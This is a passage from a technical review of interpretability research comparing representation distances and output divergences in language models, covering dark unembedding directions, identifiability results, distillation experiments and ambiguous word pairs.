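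Removing the dark band after layer 3 raised the loss considerably on 13,268 tokens of English web text. Also removing the next-darkest band made the model's generated text break down into repeated fragments. The rest of the spectrum mattered less. When Cancedda kept the dark band but removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

In another experiment, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between different texts at the same position instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text and has no earlier context, so the swap left its state intact while changing all the others. The loss no longer depended sharply on whether the swap included the dark band. When Cancedda applied the filters only to the first token, the sharp dependence returned. Cancedda concluded that the dark directions mainly serve the attention sink.

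#### Reliance on context

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found another use for the dark directions, closer to Cancedda's initial idea. They experimented on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again took the last 5 per cent of directions. They never altered the first token's state, so the attention sink there could not explain their results. In each experiment, they exchanged or scaled the dark components in four consecutive layers, then restored each altered hidden state to its original length.

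The first experiment tested copying, using inputs made of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which a language model normally repeats almost perfectly. Swapping the dark components between different inputs in Qwen3-8B reduced copying accuracy by up to 95 per cent when the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. The control swapped components from the middle of the spectrum, using enough directions to raise the loss on Wikipedia text as much as the dark swaps did, and left copying largely intact. In Llama, the dark swaps also reduced accuracy more than the control did, but by much less than in Qwen.

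Next, they used passages that contradict the answer the model gives without a passage. One names Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan as the star of the film *Crocodile Dundee*. They shuffled the dark components among the text positions in layers 20 to 23 and counted how often the model still gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its original answer. They also asked yes/no questions without a passage, which the model has to answer from what it learned in training. The table gives the share of questions on which the model gave the higher probability to the passage's answer (first two rows) or the correct answer (other three).

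| Questions | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Middle shuffled | Dark shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Middle shuffled | Dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Memory (cities) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory (sports) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
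| Memory (celebrities) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark components made the model far less likely to follow the passage and barely affected its memory, while the control did the reverse. The effect grew with the number of directions, and on NQ-Swap the share fell to 0.76 with the last 32 directions, 0.63 with 64 and 0.37 with 128. An unrelated wrong answer gained about as much probability as the remembered answer, so the shuffle didn't specifically push the model back to what it remembered.

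Scaling the dark components gave similar evidence. Enlarging them in layers 20 to 23 made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking them had the opposite effect. In Llama, though, the benefit peaked at a small enlargement and declined with larger ones.

The control is limited because it matches the damage to ordinary text, not the size of the change. In Qwen3-8B, matching the damage from shuffling 205 dark directions took 2,648 middle ones. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of damage differ, but not how two equally large changes would compare. Kuleshova and colleagues also don't know how the dark components help a model retrieve information from a passage, though they suspect that the components influence the attention heads.

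They also used the finding to build a detector for answers that are unfaithful to a given text. It mainly uses the dark component's share of the hidden state's length, which tends to be higher when the model relies on the text. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. On a question-answering dataset with Llama-2-7B, the dark share alone scored 0.72. The shares for the same number of middle and random directions scored 0.50 and 0.52, respectively.

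The full detector adds an output-space measure, the JSD between the token distributions before and after a feed-forward step. This is meant to indicate how much the model draws on stored knowledge. The combination was only sometimes better than its parts. It scored 0.71 for summaries by Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.69 for the dark share and 0.64 for the JSD, but for summaries by Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.65, no better than the JSD alone.

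*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) offers related evidence from probes, small networks trained to extract information from hidden states. On one task with a Llama base model, a probe at layer 2 ranked the right answer in its top ten 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the logit lens at its best layer. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and this one had access to the whole hidden state, not only its dark part. The interventions on Qwen and Llama are stronger evidence because they changed what the models did.

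Two hidden states at layer 20 can give similar distributions through the logit lens and still lead the model to different answers, if they differ in directions that the unembedding barely reads but later layers use. L2 distance includes this difference but doesn't separate it from differences in other directions. To test whether the difference between the two states affects the output, a researcher can copy one state into the other's run, let the remaining layers process it, and measure the KL divergence between that run's original and new output distributions.

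### Small logit changes that decide between likely tokens

No layers follow the final hidden state, so it seems that a change there that barely moves the logits can barely change the prediction. Xu tested this on ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Each model predicted the next token on 1,024 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in the bottom 5 per cent of singular directions with its average over 512 other documents.

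For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces of equal size and rescaled each change to the same length. Xu held the normalisation's divisor fixed throughout, so the changes could not affect the output through the divisor, as entropy neurons do.

The logits moved less than under the random changes, as the small singular values imply, with a squared distance 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. But in every model the average KL divergence was several times larger (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B, for example), and so was the rise in loss. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent under the random changes.

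#### How a smaller change can matter more

Xu's explanation starts from a sentence such as "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits together hardly affects the prediction, but a much smaller change in the gap between them can reverse which word is more likely. A toy model with 100 tokens and two coordinates shows how this relates to singular values. The row for "cup" is (1, 0.5), the row for "glass" is (1, −0.5), and the other 98 rows are all (−1, 0). After we subtract the average row, the singular value is 2.8 for the first coordinate and 0.71 for the second.

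The hidden state (4, 0) gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.49 each. Moving one unit along the first coordinate makes both slightly more likely and the other 98 tokens less likely, with a KL divergence of 0.018 nats. Moving one unit along the second coordinate changes the logits a quarter as much, but it raises "cup" to 0.72 and lowers "glass" to 0.27, so the KL divergence is 0.118 nats, over six times larger. The order reverses if we start from (0, 0), where all 100 tokens are equally likely. The same moves then give KL divergences of 0.080 nats for the first coordinate and 0.0025 nats for the second.

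The general reason is visible when we write both measures as sums over pairs of tokens. If $\delta_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit, $V$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the squared distance that the logits move after we remove any shared shift, then

$$D = \frac1V\sum_{s<t}(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac12\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2$$

The second formula is the weighted variance from the previous section in another form. Pythia's unembedding has about 50,000 rows, which form over a billion pairs, nearly all of them between tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. The logit distance counts every pair equally, whereas KL divergence depends almost entirely on the few pairs in which both tokens are likely. A direction has a small singular value if the rows as a whole differ little along it, but the rows for the two most likely tokens may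 still differ a lot.

#### Evidence for the explanation

Xu checked whether the two most probable tokens differ along the bottom directions. For each document, Xu subtracted the unembedding row of the second most probable token from that of the first and calculated the share of the difference's squared length that lay in the bottom band. A random direction would have a share of 5 per cent. The top two tokens had several times that, while two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary had less than 5 per cent. Most of this gap is a general feature of common tokens. Pairs drawn according to how often the models predict them had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs, and the share for the top two tokens was 29 to 59 per cent higher than that.

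The explanation also implies that the effect should disappear if the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Xu tested this by varying the softmax temperature, a constant that divides all the logits. At a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution, the KL divergence was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of the random changes. At a temperature of 8, which flattens it, the ratio was 0.09 to 0.30, almost the same as for the logit distance.

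In another test, Xu replaced a document's bottom component with that of a second document, whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine of the ten models, this moved the odds between the two tokens towards the second document's. The median share of the gap closed, beyond what random replacements achieved, ranged from 15 to 54 per cent across those models. The result for the tenth model, Qwen3-8B, was too uncertain to count.

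The effect varied widely between documents. For the median document, changing the bottom directions raised the loss about as much as a random change did. The tenth of documents with the largest excess over a random change accounted for most of the total excess. In these documents, the leading candidates for the next token differ strongly along the bottom directions.

In nine of the ten models, removing the 5 per cent of directions with the largest singular values increased the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5 per cent. But the bottom directions change the prediction more relative to how far they move the logits. Across most of the spectrum, that ratio stays within a factor of about two of its value for the random changes, and it rises steeply only in the last few bands.

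A common way to compress a matrix is to drop its smallest singular directions. When Xu dropped the smallest 20 per cent from the unembedding, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than when dropping the same number of random directions. Choosing which singular directions to drop by ranking them on the approximate KL divergence from removing each one raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than dropping random directions.

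### Whether the findings conflict

Xu's result seems to contradict the idea of a quasi-null space, but the five studies changed different things.

| Study | Directions | State changed | Normalisation's divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | last 12 of 768 in GPT-2 Small, last 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B | final | recomputed, then frozen for comparison |
| Sun and colleagues | last 10 in Gemma 2 2B | layer 25 | recomputed, then frozen for comparison |
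| Cancedda | last 5 per cent | after one layer at a time | recomputed |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | last 5 per cent | four consecutive layers, mostly in the middle | recomputed |
| Xu | last 5 per cent | final | frozen, then recomputed as a check |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the results cover different numbers of directions. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest dozen singular values of the unembedding are close to zero. In Xu's ten models, the average squared singular value in the bottom 5 per cent of directions is still 31 to 41 per cent of the average over all directions, and the values don't drop sharply where that bottom 5 per cent begins. Most of these directions affect the logits weakly but not negligibly.

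Xu could separate the two groups in the two Qwen models because their bottom bands include two or three directions with singular values near zero. These directions made up about 40 per cent of the squared length of Xu's changes. When Xu left them out, the KL divergence rose from 3.5 times to 7.7 times that of the random changes in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 times to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The nearly unread directions had therefore been lowering the ratio, as we would expect if they have little direct effect on the prediction.

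The adjustments to the unembedding matter less. Xu found KL divergences of 3.9 to 11.2 times the random level when the average row was not subtracted. When the learned weights were also not folded in, the result held in every model except the smallest, Pythia-70M.

Xu also recomputed the normalisation's divisor after each change, and the KL divergence was still well above that of the random changes, so freezing the divisor doesn't explain Xu's result either. The two studies describe different ways that the same part of latent space affects the output. Entropy neurons add length and so change the model's confidence, whereas Xu replaced everything in the bottom band, including the components that distinguish the leading candidates. Xu cites a study by Baroni and colleagues, who removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by additional training. Disabling the entropy neurons then had no effect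 on the loss, which fits the explanation that they work through the normalisation.

The studies also differ in the layers they cover. The attention sink and the use of context depend on what later layers do with the dark directions, which Xu's experiments don't test. The studies' results agree at the end of the model, where they overlap. Xu notes that in Cancedda's measurements, removing the bottom band after the final layers causes a larger loss than removing random directions. Kuleshova and colleagues found that swapping dark components in the last four layers badly damaged ordinary predictions, so they left those layers out of their main experiments.

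They also measured the dark component at the final layer. It makes up 58 per cent of the hidden state's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77 per cent in Qwen3-8B, but only 25 and 11 per cent of the logit vector's length. Cosine and L2 distance depend on the hidden state's squared length, and the dark component makes up about a third of that in Llama and three fifths in Qwen. A comparison of final hidden states in Qwen3-8B may therefore depend more on the dark 5 per cent of directions than on all the others together.

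Hu and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on HARP, a method for detecting hallucinations, report that removing the bottom 5 per cent of directions at the final layer leaves the ranking of the top tokens intact. Joshi and colleagues (2025) likewise found that task accuracy barely changed. But when Xu repeated HARP's removal on Llama-3.1-8B with web text, the original top token stayed first in only 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random removals of the same length. Xu's prompts and scoring differed from HARP's, so both results may be correct for their own material.

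In the Qwen models, whether HARP's removal looked milder than the random removals depended on the measure, even within Xu's own test. The original top token stayed first in 15 to 16 per cent of documents after HARP's removal and in 5 to 13 per cent after the random ones, so HARP's looks slightly milder. But in Qwen3-8B, that token's median rank fell to 37,732 after HARP's removal and only to 1,110 after the random ones, and the KL divergence was 1.3 times as large after HARP's.

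## Two models with nearly the same outputs and different representations

Xu's experiments changed hidden states within a single model. Between two separately trained models, hidden-state and output measures can disagree even more. The models can give almost the same predictions even when no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. Whether a researcher notices this mismatch depends on how they compare the predictions, and KL divergence is a poor choice.

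### Comparing states up to a linear map

Separately trained models may use their coordinates differently. Suppose we copy a model and swap the first two coordinates in every final hidden state and in every row of the unembedding. All the logits stay the same, so the copy makes identical predictions. But the state (2, 0, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0), and the L2 distance between the two is 2.83 and the cosine distance is 1. A raw cosine or L2 distance between separately trained models therefore means little.

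Park and colleagues showed that the unembedding can offset any invertible linear transformation in this way. Researchers therefore ask how well a linear map of one model's states can approximate the other's.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a standard tool for comparing representations. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs. Projecting each model's states onto a direction in its latent space gives two numbers per input, one from each model. CCA finds the pair of directions for which these numbers correlate most strongly across the inputs, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it runs out of directions. The average of these correlations, called the mean canonical correlation, is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets of states exactly, and close to 0 if they have almost no linear relation.

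### Identical predictions and the diversity condition

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models whose predictions have the form

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector that the unembedding reads for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is the unembedding's row for token $y$. Language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens.

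The starting point is an older result called linear identifiability. It requires a diversity condition, which means the model uses its whole latent space. If the space has $M$ coordinates, there must be $M+1$ tokens $y_0, \dots, y_M$ for which the $M$ differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and $M+1$ inputs for which the same is true of $f$. The earlier toy model with three tokens and three coordinates fails this condition, because two differences cannot span three dimensions. Two copies of it could make identical predictions but have unrelated values in the third coordinate. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 coordinates, so it easily meets the condition.

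If two models always give exactly the same predictions and one of them meets the diversity condition, then an invertible linear map relates their final states. The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator:

$$\log p(y_i\,|\,x) - \log p(y_0\,|\,x) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_i) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand side must be too. Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the $M$ differences for the first model, and $L'$ the same matrix for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. The diversity condition makes $L$ invertible, so

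$$f(x) = L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$$

The matrix $L^{-\top}L'^\top$ doesn't depend on the input, so one linear map works for every input.

This is a reason to ignore linear maps when comparing models, since they are exactly the changes that cannot affect the predictions. But Nielsen and colleagues cite a counterargument from Kornblith and colleagues, who say a similarity measure should ignore only rotations and reflections because the relative sizes of activations matter for a model's task. The identifiability result also covers only the last vector before the softmax, and proving something similar for earlier layers is an open problem.

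### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same predictions, so in practice it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear relations between the models' states. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between the predictions doesn't guarantee this. However small we require the divergence to be, some pair of models meets the requirement but has final states that are not linear maps of each other.

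A small example uses four tokens and two-dimensional hidden states. In the first model, the unembedding rows for A, B, C and D are $(\rho, 0)$, $(0, \rho)$, $(-\rho, 0)$ and $(0, -\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the length of every row. One input leads to each token, and its hidden state is the unit vector in the direction of that token's row. The second model swaps the rows of C and D, along with the corresponding hidden states. The input that leads to C now has the state (0, −1) instead of (−1, 0), and the input that leads to D has (−1, 0) instead of (0, −1). The states for A and B are unchanged.

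No linear map takes one model's representations to the other's. Such a map would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and send (−1, 0) to (0, −1). Only the identity leaves the first two points unchanged, and it also leaves (−1, 0) unchanged.

For every input, the most likely token is still the same in both models, and only the probabilities of the unlikely tokens differ. For the input that leads to C, the least likely token is A in the first model and B in the second. Lengthening the rows scales up all the logits, so the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and the differences among the unlikely tokens contribute less and less to the KL divergence.

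| Row length $\rho$ | KL (nats) | JSD (nats) | L2 between logit vectors | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.024 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.0017 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 0.000004 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

The hidden states are the same in all three rows of the table, so the canonical correlation doesn't change. It is 0.5 because the two models' states agree perfectly along one diagonal of the plane and are uncorrelated along the other.

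Nielsen and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the rows spread evenly around a circle and a rearrangement that left almost no linear relation between the two models' representations. As the row length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also showed that when every input has one correct label, two models can both have training loss arbitrarily close to zero without their states being linearly related.

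These proofs show that such pairs of models exist, but the construction depends on both models being almost certain about every input. Language models are often uncertain, which limits how much their representations can differ while their outputs stay nearly the same. As with "cup" and "glass" in Xu's example, two models with a small KL divergence must have nearly the same gap between the logits of any two likely tokens. The more often a text has several likely next tokens, the more of these gaps must nearly match. The theorem doesn't establish how similar ordinary language models are, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that learned representations often seem robust to changes in the data, architecture and training method.

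### A test with trained image classifiers

To see whether anything similar happens after real training, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the final layer only two coordinates so that they could plot the states. Photographs of the same class formed clusters, and some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. But the order of the clusters varied. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had almost the same loss on test data (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their states was only 0.55.

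The clusters changed places much as they do in the proof, but the two models' predictions were not close. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, more than in the first row of the paper's simulation. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.30. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. With only two coordinates, the ten classes also have to form something like a ring, where each has only two neighbours, so their order may vary more than it would in a larger space.

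### A distance based on log-probabilities

A measure that gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones would detect the rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues built one from log-probabilities and called it the log-likelihood variance distance. First, they choose a reference label $y_0$. For each other label $y$, they calculate $s_p(y)$, the standard deviation across inputs of $\log p(y|x) - \log p(y_0|x)$. The main term of the distance between models $p$ and $p'$ is then

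$$\max_y\ \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\,|\,x)}{s_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\,|\,x)}{s_{p'}(y)}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is again the standard deviation across inputs. There is a matching term for the reference label, and another set of terms in which inputs and labels exchange roles. The distance is the largest of all these. (Two further terms compare the standard deviations themselves. They make the distance a metric, but their weight in the experiments was only 0.00001.)

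Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of row length. In the simulation, lengthening the rows scaled the log-probabilities and their standard deviation by almost the same factor, so the distance stayed at 1.32 while the KL divergence fell by nearly four orders of magnitude.

A small value of this distance does guarantee similar representations. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then a measure of dissimilarity between the two models' states is at most $2M\varepsilon$. Computing that measure involves standardising each coordinate of the vectors $L^\top f(x)$ and $L'^\top f'(x)$, then finding matching directions much as in CCA. The measure ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$.

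For the CIFAR-10 models, whose latent space has two coordinates, the threshold is 0.25. The measured distance was about 1.55, which gives an upper bound of 6.2 on the dissimilarity. This bound is uninformative because the dissimilarity can't exceed 1. The threshold shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, and for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small it would be 0.00065. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound is loose, since the measured dissimilarity rises more slowly than the bound.

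The distance may still be useful where the bound guarantees nothing. In one experiment, networks with 16 to 256 units per layer learned to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with 20 random starts for each setting. Among the models that reached 90 per cent accuracy, the wider ones were closer to each other by this distance and also had more similar representations. Smaller distances went with more similar representations even before the bound took effect. These networks are very small, but the result fits earlier reports that larger models trained on more data tend towards linearly related representations.

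### Logit distance

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this rather complicated measure with a simple one. For each input, they subtract the average logit from every logit, which removes any shared shift. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' logit vectors after this step, the logit distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x)\rVert^2}$$

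For a single input, the square of this distance is Xu's $D$, which weights every pair of tokens equally. The distance is a metric between distributions, though it can be infinite. In the four-token example, it rises from 4.2 to 17.0 as the KL divergence falls towards zero.

A small logit distance implies a small KL divergence, because $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$ is always at least twice the average KL divergence. The reverse requires every token to have a probability of at least some $\tau$ (below 1/3) in both models. Then

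$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so $\tau$ is at most 1/50,257, a value reached only if every prediction is uniform. Even then, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 24 million, so an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats would allow a squared logit distance of more than 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues prove that no bound can be much tighter, and that using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead doesn't help. The reason is again that tokens unlikely in both models add almost nothing to either divergence.

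#### What a small logit distance guarantees

If the logit distance is small enough, the two models' states must be close to linearly related. For states with $m$ coordinates, the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the least variable of the $m$ directions in which they can vary. What matters is therefore the size of the logit distance relative to the spread of the logits. In the four-token example, $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$ is $2\rho^2$ and $\mu_2$ is $\rho^2$, so the bound is 0 at every row length. The actual correlation of 0.5 is consistent with this.

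CCA has a gap of its own. The mean canonical correlation can be 1 for the hidden states and 1 for the unembedding rows even though the two models make different predictions, because the linear map for the states need not match the one for the rows. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter measure, the linear identifiability dissimilarity. It takes the map $L^{-\top}L'^\top$ from the identifiability proof, applies it to the second model's states and measures how far they land from the first model's. Since the map depends on which $m+1$ tokens we use when the predictions differ, the measure averages the squared distance over all choices of tokens and then takes the square root. It is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions, and it obeys

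$$d_{\mathrm{rep}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices $L$. If the unembedding maps some directions to almost zero, $\sigma_{\min}$ is very small and the bound is weak. GPT-2 Small has a dozen singular values close to zero, so even the logit distance would give little assurance about the corresponding directions in the latent space.

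### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

These results matter for knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger or better teacher. The usual training loss includes the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. If the theory holds in practice, a student could learn to predict like its teacher without acquiring the structure researchers have found in the teacher's hidden states.

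Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained on the KL divergence with students trained to match the teacher's logits, using either the sum of absolute differences or the squared distance as the loss. They used three datasets: artificial points in seven classes; CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes; and SUB, which has generated images of birds, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher for SUB learned both the classes and the attributes. To test how much attribute information the students had kept, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could identify the attribute from a student's final states. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each.

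| Dataset | Student's loss | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | KL | 0.999 | – | 0.58 |
| | absolute logit difference | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| | squared logit distance | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | – | 0.52 |
| | absolute logit difference | 0.492 | – | 0.77 |
| | squared logit distance | 0.493 | – | 0.76 |
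| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| | absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| | squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the KL student named the bird slightly more accurately than the other students did, and more accurately than its teacher, which scored 0.91. But its states held almost no linearly readable information about the attributes, which class accuracy alone doesn't show. Its attribute accuracy was 0.06, close to the 0.03 expected by chance, while the teacher's was 0.92.

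But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect the theorem describes. On the artificial points and on SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students therefore matched the teacher less well by both measures, and the training may be partly responsible. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each logit is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability for that token, so it is close to zero for tokens to which both assign very low probability. A fairer test of the theory would compare students at equal KL divergence.

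These experiments don't include language models, for which matching every logit may be less attractive. Nielsen and colleagues point out that if a teacher's logits for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, a student trained on the logit distance will learn it. *BiLD* (Li, Zhou and Song) reports that the logits of fine-tuned language models have a more extreme long tail than those of vision models, and that this tail contains noise. Someone who only needs a student with good predictions may reasonably prefer a loss that gives the tail little weight. The case for the logit distance is strongest when the student must keep something researchers can read from the teacher's states, such as a concept that a linear probe detects.

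#### Matching intermediate layers

Another option is to match the teacher at intermediate layers as well. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) found that a student distilled only on the final outputs of GPT-2's largest version agreed with the teacher at the last layer but differed markedly in its hidden layers. Their method applies the logit lens to five student layers and the five teacher layers at the same relative depths, then adds the average JSD between the paired distributions to the training loss. Like comparing final outputs, this requires a shared vocabulary but no alignment of coordinates. Their lens omits the final normalisation, so it doesn't discard a state's length.

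They compared this with minimising the squared error between hidden states by scoring the students' answers on five sets of instructions with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. A student with 120 million parameters averaged 21.12 when trained to match the lens distributions by JSD, and 20.38 when trained to match the hidden states through a learned linear map. It scored 17.94 with FDD, an earlier method based on the asymmetric KL divergence, and 17.56 without the intermediate term.

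Matching hidden states directly therefore gave most of the improvement. The remaining advantage of 0.74 is about as large as the effect of other choices in the method. For example, matching one to four layers instead of five gave scores between 20.00 and 20.62. For a student with 340 million parameters, the advantage over matching hidden states was larger (23.72 against 21.26). The choice between two symmetric measures mattered little, since a symmetric form of KL divergence scored 20.88 and 23.52 for the two students. The comparison with FDD is harder to interpret because FDD matches how features change between layers, so it differs in more than the divergence. All these scores measure the quality of answers, not whether the students' hidden states became more like the teacher's up to a linear map.

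The benefit may also depend on the kind of training. *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training* tested hidden-layer matching in pre-training, with a Gemma 3 teacher of 3.4 billion parameters and students of 123 million and 735 million. Hidden-layer matching did not consistently beat ordinary distillation from the outputs when the amount of computation was controlled.

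### How much the outputs retain

At the last layer, the difference between two models is usually present in their output distributions, even when the KL divergence is tiny. In the four-token example with rows of length 12, the input that leads to C gives A a probability of about 4 in 100 billion in one model and 6 in a million in the other. This adds almost nothing to the KL divergence or JSD, but the log-probabilities differ by 12. Under the diversity condition, someone who knows the unembedding can recover the vector it was applied to by solving the equations from the identifiability proof for $M+1$ suitable tokens, so in principle the projection to tokens loses no information about that vector. Which differences are detected therefore depends on the measure used in output space, and KL divergence and JSD miss much that the logit distance picks up.

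This argument applies to the vector after the final normalisation, which has already removed the hidden state's length. It also assumes precise log-probabilities for enough tokens, and the directions that barely affect the logits need the most precision. Information in earlier layers can also be lost in the projection to the output. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* reports that a teacher's intermediate states may encode the right answer to a reasoning problem when its output does not, partly because the output depends on how the prompt is formatted and which tokens stand for the answers. It proposes training probes on the teacher's hidden states, then training the student on the probes' predictions instead of the teacher's.

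## The same word in two contexts: cosine distance falls while KL divergence rises

Cosine distance and KL divergence can change in opposite directions from layer to layer, even when both compare the same word in two sentences within one model. Separately trained models are harder to compare because their coordinates may not match, but this comparison avoids that problem by using a single model, one layer at a time.

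Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that cosine distance falls while KL divergence rises for words with two meanings. They tested homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, such as "bank" (the side of a river or a financial institution), and polysemes, whose meanings are related, such as "mouse" (the animal or the computer device). In 2024, Capone and colleagues had asked language models to rate how similar two uses of such a word were. The ratings agreed moderately with human judgements but only weakly with the similarity of the models' own internal vectors.

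### Layer profiles

Scott and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, using 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's hidden states in the two sentences. They then applied the logit lens to both states and measured the cosine distance between the resulting logits, as well as the KL divergence between the token distributions.

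Some KL values in the late layers of the two larger models were infinite. Scott and colleagues discarded these and ranked the rest on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model and words | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, homonyms | cosine, hidden states | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | KL | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
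| GPT-2 Small, polysemes | cosine, hidden states | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| | cosine, logits | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.410 |
| | KL | 1.40 | 8.60 | 16.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, homonyms | cosine, hidden states | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | cosine, logits | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | KL (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, homonyms | cosine, hidden states | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | cosine, logits | – | 0.71 | 0.61 |
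| | KL (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the cosine distance between the hidden states peaks in the middle layers and then falls, while the KL divergence keeps rising. The fall reverses about a third of the earlier rise in GPT-2, over four fifths of it in Qwen and all of it in Llama, where the rise was small.

Each measure therefore understates the difference between the two uses in some layers. Someone who used only cosine distance would conclude that the model separates them less clearly in the late layers, where its predictions differ most. KL divergence understates the difference in the middle layers, where it is lower than in the late layers even though the hidden states are furthest apart.

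Scott and colleagues' averages don't support their further claim that the hidden states are least separated where the predictions are most separated. In GPT-2, the late cosine distance is more than twice the early one. In Qwen, the distance rises again at the end, reaching 0.50 at the last layer, which does not differ significantly from the 0.53 across the other layers.

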